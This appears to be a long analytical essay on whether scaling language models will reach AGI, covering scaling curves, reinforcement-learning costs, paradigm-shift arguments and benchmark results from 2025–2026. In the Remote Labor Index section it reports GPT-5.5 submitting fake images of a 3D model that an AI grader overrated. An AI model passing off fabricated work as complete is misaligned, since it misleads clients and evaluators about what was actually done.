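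Test scores are closer to what people care about, but they can't rise in a straight line for long. Suppose a model's score on a test rises from 20 to 80 percent when it uses 100 times as much inference-time computation, which is 30 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, another tenfold increase would bring the score to an impossible 110 percent, so the straight line has to be the middle of an S-shaped curve. In one common version of that curve, each tenfold increase multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor. The odds are 1 to 4 at 20 percent and 4 to 1 at 80 percent. That is a 16-fold rise over two tenfold increases, so the factor is 4. The next two tenfold increases bring the score to 94 percent and then 98.5 percent.

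This is good progress on an exam but slow for work that needs great reliability. Bouchard's definition of AGI requires a system to match people on tasks they get right 99.999 percent of the time. On the same curve, going from 80 percent to 99.999 percent would take about 20 million times as much computation. Real systems may improve much faster, for instance by checking their own work, but the calculation shows how heavily forecasts depend on the shape of a curve that nobody has derived.

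A forecast of AGI goes further than extending a trend, because no point on the graph is known to correspond to AGI. Amodei skips this step in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), where he writes that scaling laws "predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities" and have more than a decade of evidence behind them. He expects his "country of geniuses" to arrive if they continue for another year or two. But the published scaling laws for language models predict loss. Amodei's claim about general capabilities is a judgement based on many separate test scores and on what the models can do in practice, and though it may well be right, it doesn't follow from the laws.

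How much a long run of successful predictions should raise our confidence in a hypothesis depends on how likely those successes would have been if it were wrong. Amodei told Patel that he gave his hypothesis about a 50 percent chance when he first saw scaling work, in 2019, and that by February 2026 he was at 90. To justify moving from even odds to 9 to 1, the evidence in between must have been nine times as likely if he was right as if he was wrong. Suppose continued progress was certain if he was right. Then it must have had only about an 11 percent chance if he was wrong. However, many critics expect scaling to bring large gains and then stop short of AGI. Someone who would have given seven more years of gains a 70 percent chance even on that view should move only from 50 percent to 59.

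Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar judgement in a 2021 discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He counted GPT-3 as "some evidence" for Amodei's view, because Amodei seemed to have predicted something like it. But it didn't persuade him that the same design with 300 trillion parameters would match a person. He thought that complicated systems usually contain thresholds as well as smooth curves, and that only ignorance makes them look smooth throughout. Ngo replied that thresholds in AI may have less effect than we expect, since people will do whatever the machines can't do yet.

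The Chicago pile supports Yudkowsky here, because it became self-sustaining at a layer that only the theory could predict. A similar threshold could bring AGI sooner than a trend suggests, or leave a system just short of AGI through years of steady improvement.

### Ord's estimate of the cost of reinforcement learning

Even a reliable trend ends when nobody can afford the next step. In October 2025 Toby Ord, whose work Bouchard cites, estimated how much computation each gain from reinforcement learning requires. He started with two graphs that OpenAI published for o1, its first model trained to reason at length. Both show scores on AIME, a mathematics contest for school students. Scores rose from roughly 20 to 80 percent with a hundred times as much inference-time computation, but only from about 33 to 66 percent with a hundred times as much computation for reinforcement learning.

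The slope for reinforcement learning is therefore about half as steep. Each step along these graphs is a tenfold increase in computation, so the same improvement takes twice as many tenfold increases. A later graph supports this. Between the start of o1's training and the end of training for its successor, o3, OpenAI increased the computation used for reinforcement learning by a factor of about 10,000, and scores rose from about 26 to 88 percent.

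Ord then compared this with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about a hundred times more of it, and other researchers had estimated that matching such a step takes about a thousand times more inference-time computation. A thousand is three tenfold increases, so reinforcement learning would need six, or a million times as much:

| Gain | Increase in pretraining | Increase in inference-time computation | Increase in reinforcement learning |
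|---|---|---|---|
| From o1 to o3 | – | About 3 times | 10 times |
| From 20 to 80 percent on AIME | – | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| One GPT generation | 100 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

Part of the reason is that reinforcement learning gives the model much less to learn from than pretraining does. In pretraining, the model learns from every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and receive feedback only on whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining.

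At first, developers could greatly expand reinforcement learning while adding little to total computation, because they started with so little of it. If reinforcement learning uses 1 percent as much computation as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises the total by 9 percent, from 1.01 to 1.10 times the computation used for pretraining. Another tenfold increase makes the two stages equal, so the total is twice that of pretraining. The next brings it to 11 times, which is 5.5 times the previous total. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached the point of equality in July 2025. To gain one more GPT generation by scaling reinforcement learning alone, xAI would need a million times as many chips as the 200,000 it used.

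That leaves inference-time computation, which Ord regards as a different kind of progress. It gives a model more time to solve a problem without making it more intelligent, and the developer pays for it every time somebody uses the model.

The estimate is rough, as Ord says, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the computation axis of the o1 graphs and he combined several uncertain ratios. In the o1 scores, the slope for inference-time computation is about 1.8 times as steep as the one for reinforcement learning. With a ratio of 1.8 instead of 2, an improvement equal to one GPT generation would require about 250,000 times as much reinforcement learning, a quarter of his figure but still impractical.

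Better methods could change the answer more. Another forum user, later debating Ord's estimate with Bouchard, cited two papers from autumn 2025. By that user's account, Khatri and colleagues found that simple kinds of reinforcement learning plateau while a more careful method scales predictably, and Tan and colleagues found that the quality of the data matters more than the amount of computation. Bouchard asked whether the gains took much less computation than Ord had assumed, which is what matters here. If better algorithms reduced the computation needed for reinforcement learning by a factor of two to six each year, as they do for AI in general, a millionfold reduction would take between 8 and 20 years.

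Amodei's later remarks contradict Ord less directly than they seem to. The logarithmic trend he described to Patel is the relationship that Ord's estimate assumes, in which each further gain of the same size multiplies the cost by the same factor. They do disagree about pretraining, which Ord thought had stalled and Amodei said was still bringing gains.

Progress did not slow down in the following year. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer. Ord's ratios could still be right, because developers can also improve their methods, data and use of inference-time computation. The rising price of one input is therefore a poor guide to the overall pace.

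### The wait for a new paradigm

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that AGI isn't necessarily far off even if critics of language models are right that it needs a new paradigm, or basic approach. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. The transformer, the network design behind language models, was nine years old in 2026, so he expects an equally important advance in about nine more years. Deep learning in its modern form was 16 years old, so he expects an advance of that size in about 16. He gives a 25 percent chance that the wait will be only three years for the smaller advance and five for the larger.

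Alexander doesn't show the formula, but his figures follow from a single assumption, that we are at a random moment in the gap between the last advance and the next. Let t be the number of years since the last one, and f the fraction of the gap that has already passed. The whole gap is then t/f years long, and the remaining wait is t/f − t. This is no more than x years if f is at least t/(t + x). Because f is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability is

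P(wait ≤ x) = 1 − t/(t + x) = x/(t + x)

With t = 9 and x = 3, this is 3/12, or 25 percent. The same formula also gives much longer waits:

| Chance that the advance has come | As important as the transformer (t = 9) | As important as deep learning (t = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 3 years | 5.3 years |
| 50 percent | 9 years | 16 years |
| 75 percent | 27 years | 48 years |
| 90 percent | 81 years | 144 years |

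Anyone who accepts the 25 percent chance of a wait of three years or less must also accept a 10 percent chance of a wait of more than 81 years. The average wait is infinite because the probability of very long waits falls too slowly. Alexander calls the law "a useful upper bound" because he expects the growing number of researchers to shorten the wait, but a distribution with such a long tail is an odd choice for an upper bound.

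The formula works well when applied at a random moment. In a gap of any length, the next advance will then come within the predicted median half the time. But people are asking about the next paradigm now because AI is advancing fast and attracting a lot of money, so the moment isn't random. Those conditions could mean that the next advance is close or that a very productive idea has only just got going. The formula also gives strange results just after a breakthrough. A month after the transformer appeared, it would have given even odds of an equally important advance within another month.

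Alexander's list of past advances shows how much the formula's result can vary. The list has multi-layer networks in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010, so someone who used the formula in 1976 would have expected the next advance around 1985, 25 years too early. The four largest advances on his list, from the first neural networks in the 1950s to the transformer in 2017, came about 20 years apart on average. If such advances arrive at random at that steady rate, the chance of one in the next three years is about 14 percent, regardless of the transformer's age. Alexander could answer that far more people now work on AI. That is a good reason to raise the estimate, but the estimate would then depend on a view of what causes new ideas rather than on Lindy's law.

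Even a new paradigm as important as the transformer might not be enough for AGI. If the next one has an even chance of being enough, the 25 percent becomes 12.5 percent, before allowing for the time it takes to develop.

Alexander thinks a new paradigm would catch up quickly. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computers. He also suggests that new paradigms take over when an old one stops turning scale into results. On this view, if language models stall, companies will spend a few months trying alternatives researchers have already proposed, and progress will continue from where it left off. He therefore regards current scaling as the best guide to the future, even if language models never reach AGI.

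Bouchard objects to this kind of argument because it relies on an unknown cause appearing in time to continue the trend. Trends sometimes continue after the technology behind them is replaced. Computation kept getting cheaper as engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits. But airliners, which became much faster when jets replaced propellers, still cruise at about the same speed as they did around 1960.

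Sutton's co-founder, Khurram Javed, gives a reason to expect a slower change. He told Sequoia Capital that systems which learn continually would at first perform worse than language models, and that the big companies are too committed to their products to accept that. He also thinks developers would have to train the new systems from scratch. Javed is explaining why his own small company has a chance, and a big company might be more willing to switch if its models had stopped improving. But if he is right, AI would not simply continue from where language models left off.

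### Seven years from obscurity to AGI

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, argued at length with Bouchard in 2025 about how quickly a new paradigm could develop. They agree that language models won't become AGI. Bouchard had written that even if somebody discovered the right paradigm soon, it was extremely unlikely to go from first idea to working AGI within seven years.

Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which someone in 2018 describes an approach to AI that exists in only a paper or two and that almost nobody takes seriously. This person predicts that within seven years, people will have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it and written 40,000 papers about it. The best AI of 2018 can't pass a science test for 13-year-olds, but the person predicts that the new systems will pass doctoral exams in every field and solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.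 Almost anyone in 2018 would have called this extremely unlikely, but language models fulfilled the predictions. Byrnes added that a new paradigm today would start with far more computing power and better software.

Bouchard answered that language models had made enormous progress in seven years and were still not AGI. Even among people who expected them to reach AGI, most thought in 2025 that it would take another two to seven years, or 9 to 14 in total. If language models are the wrong path, as both Bouchard and Byrnes believe, their history shows how fast AI can improve but not how long it takes to reach AGI. Another reader doubted that the software would help as much as Byrnes hoped, because engineers have tuned much of it for today's methods.

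Byrnes thought it was easy to defend the claim that seven years might not be enough. But Bouchard had said it was extremely unlikely to be enough, which Byrnes took to mean a chance below 10 percent, and he saw no argument for a number that low. His own starting point was about 50 percent, because some developments in AI take less than seven years and others take more.

Bouchard conceded that the estimate was an intuition from watching the field, and offered other comparisons. By Bouchard's count, 41 years passed between the invention of backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust a network's parameters, and deep learning's first great success in image recognition. Yann LeCun published a plan for human-level AI in 2022, and two years later said it would take at least another decade and probably much more. Sutton also published a plan in 2022, and gave a 25 percent chance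 of understanding intelligence by 2030. Bouchard warned that such figures are closer to goals than forecasts, and that researchers tend to be optimistic about their own ideas.

These cases support a longer estimate than Byrnes's, but not one close to zero. The 41 years include long periods when computers were too slow and few people worked on neural networks, and neither is true now. LeCun and Sutton were describing their own programmes, and Byrnes argues that a different one might succeed.

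The disagreement matters a lot to Alexander's argument. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that the right paradigm appears within three years. If it then has a 50 percent chance of producing AGI within seven more years, the chance of AGI within ten years is at least 12.5 percent. If the paradigm's chance of producing AGI in those seven years is instead below 10 percent, this route contributes less than 2.5 percentage points. We can't use past cases to choose between these figures, because no approach to AI has yet gone from a first paper to a system agreed to be AGI.

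## What AI progress up to late 2026 shows

It is too early to judge forecasts about the 2030s, but critics and proponents of scaling also made predictions about 2025 and 2026, and both sides got some of them badly wrong.

### What critics predicted

In November 2025 Bouchard asked why there was "not one example" of a language model producing a correct and novel idea in any academic field. There are now many, and Genewein and colleagues list several from 2026, including OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion. The proof shows that when an outside force pushes the fluid, the solution can stop being smooth in a finite time.

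Another AI proof settled VP versus VNP, a question about computation that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two numbers calculated from a square grid of numbers. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20 by 20 grid, the determinant takes about 3,000 multiplications, while the permanent is a sum of 2.4 × 10^18 products. The best shortcuts for the permanent still take tens of millions of steps, and that number roughly doubles with each extra row. VP ≠ VNP means that no method for computing the permanent using only additions and multiplications can avoid this kind of rapid growth. Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs of it in November 2026, with versions that a computer can check, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog.

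Bouchard's claim may already have been wrong in 2025. Genewein and colleagues also cite a 2025 system that found faster ways to multiply matrices. A language model suggested changes to programs, and the system kept the ones that passed automatic tests. Bouchard could reply that the tests deserve much of the credit, but mathematicians also discard most of their ideas after checking them and still get credit for the rest.

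In September 2026, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two well-known critics of AI companies, made a different objection in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, arguing that the summer's mathematical results were less novel than they looked. It is fair to ask how much any proof owes to earlier human work. But a model could not simply have copied the VP ≠ VNP proofs, which came two months later and answered a question that experts had failed to settle for more than 40 years.

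Taylor (2026) points out in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that OpenAI's mathematical results that summer came with proofs others could check independently. The proofs are weaker evidence about whether AI can have new ideas in economics or philosophy, two of the other fields Bouchard mentioned, because no computer can check an idea in those fields.

Bouchard also wrote that scaling was "running out of steam", that this would probably become more apparent over the coming years, and that the valuations of AI companies would inevitably crash. A year later, progress had sped up and Anthropic had sold shares to the public with great success. Bouchard gave no date for the crash, so it could still come. The forecast that AGI had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving by the end of 2032 is also still open, although some of the reasoning behind it has failed.

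### What proponents predicted

Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains some of the largest models, said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human within two years. Those two years have passed, and AI systems still fail at much ordinary office work.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, made more precise predictions. It described AI taking over AI research within a few years. In a forum thread started by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, one reader noted that the scenario predicted the best models would score 85 percent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the end of August 2025. The actual best score was 75 percent, up from about 64 percent when the scenario came out, or roughly half the predicted gain.

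Other forecasts use the "time horizon", a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled fairly good arguments that the time horizon might reach 8 hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt noted that there had been no very large jumps, even though developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. Progress in 2025 was only about 50 percent faster than the historical rate.

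Anyone who relied on the historical rate then made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress. METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months. At that rate, it would have grown from about one hour in March 2025 to about seven hours by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update that month, reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The comparison is rough because the 2026 tasks were new and harder, but changing the tasks is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

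*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of total computation. It put the pace at the time at about tenfold a year. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about the same pace, so the slowdown had not appeared by November.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made the closest forecast. On 14 January 2026, her median forecast was a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. Within weeks she thought her forecasts for software engineering were "much too conservative", as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's November figure was close to her original forecast.

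OpenAI says it met the goal it set in autumn 2025 of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported OpenAI's finding that its agents completed only 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours. Whether OpenAI met its goal depends on how often an intern has to succeed. Its next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, will be harder to meet.

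### Three measurements

The most useful recent measurements differ in what they ask an AI to do and in who decides whether it succeeded:

| Test | Task | Judge | Earlier best result | Best result in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | A research-level mathematics problem | Computer | About 5 percent (July 2025) | 97.6 percent |
| METR's time horizon | A self-contained technical task | Mostly computer | About 1 hour (March 2025) | Up to 27 hours |
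| Remote Labor Index | A paid freelance project | People | 2.5 percent (October 2025) | 41.3 percent |

FrontierMath is a test from the research group Epoch AI. Professional mathematicians wrote its problems, and each has a definite answer that a computer can check. In September 2026 the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer be used to distinguish good models from better ones. A high score is impressive, but it requires less than a published proof, because a model can find the right answer without proving it.

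METR finds a model's time horizon by giving it tasks of many lengths and fitting an S-shaped curve to its successes and failures. On GPT-5's curve, the success rate is 50 percent for tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes and 80 percent for tasks of 25 minutes. If we extend the curve, the rate reaches 99 percent at about 30 seconds. A model with a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours and an equally steep curve would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of up to about six minutes. It could do some very long tasks but would still make too many mistakes for work that has to be right nearly every time.

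The human times are also uncertain. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, but this is slow and expensive for long ones. In the version METR introduced in January 2026, 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. The times for the rest were estimates.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to test how much this matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a consistent error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. The trend is therefore much more reliable than any single point on it. But METR may have given the harder tasks to more capable people, which could bias the trend too.

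The Remote Labor Index partly addresses Bouchard's complaint that benchmarks are frozen and artificial. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 real projects in fields including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. According to the Chinese news report *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026), freelancers needed a median of 11.5 hours per project. Human judges compare the AI's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

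The best score rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. American export controls forced the evaluators to stop after 218 of the 240 projects, but the model would have scored 14.6 percent even if it had failed the remaining 22. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model.

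Other results from July show why human judges matter. When the evaluators used an AI to mark the projects, it overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake images of a 3D model, and a judge could detect this only by opening the model and inspecting its shape. A project's length also poorly predicted how hard it was for an AI, so METR's time horizon may not carry over to freelance work.

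### The gap between checkable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But when they asked leading AI agents to do open-ended research and write it up, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

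METR has found similar weaknesses. In June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 solved several of METR's hardest software tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. In September, METR found that a later version, Mythos 5.2, was substantially better than another recent Claude model on checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

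METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, and models from a year earlier "clearly below" it.

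The gap looks largest inside the companies that build the models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. He used a stricter horizon, the length of task that a model completes successfully 80 percent of the time. One extrapolation put this horizon at 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

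Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's own figure of up to 27 hours is for a 50 percent success rate, so the 80 percent horizon should be several times shorter. When Naam compared the same models on both sides, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. Some of the tasks employees assign may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Even so, a model that handles a day's work on a test but only minutes of real work at the same reliability is much less useful than the test suggests.

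In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's combined index of AI tests.

AI agents do well at some programming work and poorly at other programming work. In the OpenAI data that Udinmwen reports, agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. A program can give the right output and pass its tests but still be slow, hard to maintain or not what the team needed.

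Todd (2026) argues in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly. He thinks AI is about two years behind on tasks that are hard to check, and that four more years of current trends would probably make it superhuman at many of them. Developers can still train models on these tasks, though checking the results takes longer, and some of what models learn from mathematics and programming carries over to them.

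Todd and Kapoor's team could both be right. Suppose open-ended work always lags two years behind checkable work. The horizon on checkable tasks was under an hour in late 2024, so the gap between the two horizons would now be more than 26 hours, and it would keep growing for as long as the trend continued. Open-ended work would still reach a 27-hour horizon by late 2028. But if the lag is getting longer, Todd's forecast is too early. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on open-ended tasks to remain hard to establish, which makes it difficult to tell whether the lag is constant or growing.

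This gap matters for the scaling-only claim because reinforcement learning has improved models most on tasks where a computer can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one. Amodei's remaining doubt about his forecast concerned tasks without such a check, and the 2026 results suggest that he was right to be unsure about them.

### Learning from few examples and after training

Critics often say that scaling cannot give AI the ability to learn from a few examples or to keep learning while in use. Progress on these abilities is harder to see than progress in mathematics.

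Self-driving cars are a good test of learning from little experience, because people learn to drive quickly. A reporter for Transformer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence in Florida, or 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's driverless system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, about 130,000 times as many, plus billions in simulation. This ratio exaggerates the difference, because a teenager has already spent years learning to see and move, and Waymo's cars covered many of those miles after they could already drive. But if the true ratio were a hundred times smaller, Waymo's system would still have needed about 1,300 times as many miles as the reporter.

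Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, but only temporarily. Developers normally fix a model's parameters before releasing it, so the model itself does not improve from the work it does afterward. An agent can write notes and read them later, and developers can train a successor on records of its work. Neither is quite how an employee learns a job, although notes may be good enough for some jobs.

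A model can perform very well without being able to adapt. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained small models only on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. The best models nearly always gave valid directions, but the map reconstructed from their answers contained impossible streets. When the researchers closed 1 percent of the streets, accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to about 67 percent in one case. In another experiment, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello developed an internal picture of the board and used it to choose moves. Learning to predict can therefore give a model either a good or a bad picture of the world, and a high score on familiar cases does not show which it has.

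Some researchers are trying methods meant to learn more efficiently. Yann LeCun's approach trains a system to predict an abstract summary of what will happen next, rather than every pixel or word. A robot using Meta's version, V-JEPA 2, followed commands to move objects it had not seen before. Critics want this kind of adaptation, but the robot showed it only on a very narrow range of tasks.

METR's time horizon is weak evidence of how well models learn on the job, because its tasks are self-contained. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* recommends thinking of a two-hour task as what a new hire or freelancer with no prior knowledge of the project could do in two hours. A model could reach a very long horizon on such tasks without remembering anything from one to the next. The much weaker results at OpenAI, Google and Epoch come from real workplaces, where tasks often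 depend on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. These results fit the critics' view that models' poor learning after training is a serious weakness, although vague instructions and high standards could explain part of the difference.

### How much of the progress was scaling

Genewein and colleagues divide the growth in AI's resources into three yearly factors. Cheaper hardware contributes about 1.5, higher spending on hardware about 2.5, and better algorithms at least 3:

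1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

Genewein and colleagues round the combined growth down to tenfold a year. This is growth in "effective compute", the amount of computation that would have the same effect without the better algorithms. Because the factors multiply, we can calculate each one's share of the growth from its logarithm, which gives 55 percent for more computation and 45 percent for better algorithms. They also cite a higher estimate for algorithms, sixfold a year, which would raise the algorithms' share to 58 percent.

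This division assumes that a better algorithm brings the same efficiency gain at every scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues questioned that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier work had estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach's team tested important innovations on small models and added estimates for others, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest seemed to come from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with more computation.

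If a new design halves the cost of training a small model but cuts the cost of a large one by 99 percent, the gain can't be divided between design and scale. The design would hardly matter without the larger budget, much of which would be wasted on the old design. Gundlach's result also conflicts with Genewein's view that algorithmic gains come largely from many small changes. If a single design produced most of the past gains, they are a less reliable guide to progress over the next few years.

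Recent methods make it even harder to tell how much progress comes from scaling alone. Expanding reinforcement learning uses more computation, but somebody also has to create the practice problems and the programs that mark the answers. Giving a model more computation at inference time improves results only if the model has learned to use the extra time well. Agent software can improve results without any change to the model.

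The July results on the Remote Labor Index combined several of these changes. The evaluators added a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back until the work passed or the money ran out. They also allowed Fable 5 up to $150 a project, compared with $50 for the other models, because it cost more to run. The jump from 2.5 to 16.1 percent therefore reflects a better model, a new procedure and a larger budget. The Center for AI Safety thought the extra spending led to better work because of the second agent.

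A clean test of the strict scaling-only claim would be to train a model with a method from 2020 and the computation available in 2026, then compare it with current models. No company has a commercial reason to do this, because it would be expensive and would probably produce a worse model.

AI now also helps to improve AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much this speeds up Anthropic's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities had been advancing since October 2025 at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own research probably caused most of the increase. Mowshowitz notes that this is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario that had been too optimistic about coding scores in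 2025.

Outsiders cannot fully assess this finding, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. If the finding is right, scale and ideas are even harder to separate, because companies can use computation to run AI agents that look for better methods.

Very little of this progress came from a theory of intelligence. Developers tried reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, saw scores rise and did more of it. Theory helped with some choices, such as learning rates, but it did not predict which abilities would appear. Researchers also understand little about the finished models. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026), Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01 percent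 of a leading model's inner workings.

Hilton was responding to an essay by Nick Cammarata of the AI start-up Goodfire, who thinks neural networks may be much easier to understand than they look. For example, a unit in an old image-recognition network responded to both cars and cats, which had seemed impossible to make sense of. Cammarata argues that the unit was detecting a V shape found in both. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Even if Cammarata is right, the explanation came years after engineers had built the network and put it to use.

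In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) suspect that the more interesting question is whether the recent acceleration is "a change in kind or a change in budget", and doubt that benchmark curves can settle it. They also argue that as systems learn more for themselves, the human contribution shifts, mostly to work that nobody measures. Writing practice problems and deciding which experiments to pursue are examples. This work rarely appears on graphs of scores against computation, so such graphs can make scaling look less dependent on people than it is.

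### What researchers and company leaders expect

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, 76 percent answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". This is good evidence that the strict scaling-only claim was a minority view among researchers. It is weaker evidence against Hassabis's scale-plus-ideas claim, because someone who thinks AGI needs a few new ideas could have given the same answer. The survey also predates the results of 2026.

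Opinions about dates can change quickly. Sarma and colleagues report that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. Rewording a question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. Sarma and colleagues also note that hardly any of the dates forecast for AGI have passed, so nobody knows which forecasters deserve more trust. As of early 2026, the 2023 survey was still the most recent large one, so it too predates most of the progress described here.

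Some leaders of AI companies have also said that new ideas are needed or would help. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as betting that there is "another new architecture to find" that would improve on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. Fourteen months earlier, Altman had said, "We now know how to build AGI". Marcus presents the newer remark as a retreat, but Altman said only that a much better architecture probably exists, not that AGI requires one, and he suggested using AI to look for it. Someone who believed that current methods would reach AGI could still want a more efficient way to get there.

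LeCun and Ilya Sutskever have said more clearly that they think scaling is not enough, and both have left large AI companies to pursue other ideas. LeCun's new company has raised more than $1 billion. So has Ineffable Intelligence, where David Silver, formerly of DeepMind, hopes to build systems that learn entirely from their own experience. These founders know the field extremely well, but they also need investors to believe that today's methods will fall short. The large companies need investors to believe the opposite.

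The large companies are looking for alternatives too. An article in Transformer reports that OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new designs. But according to the article, language models are increasingly likely to reach some threshold of general intelligence before another approach overtakes them, because their developers intend to use them to improve AI.
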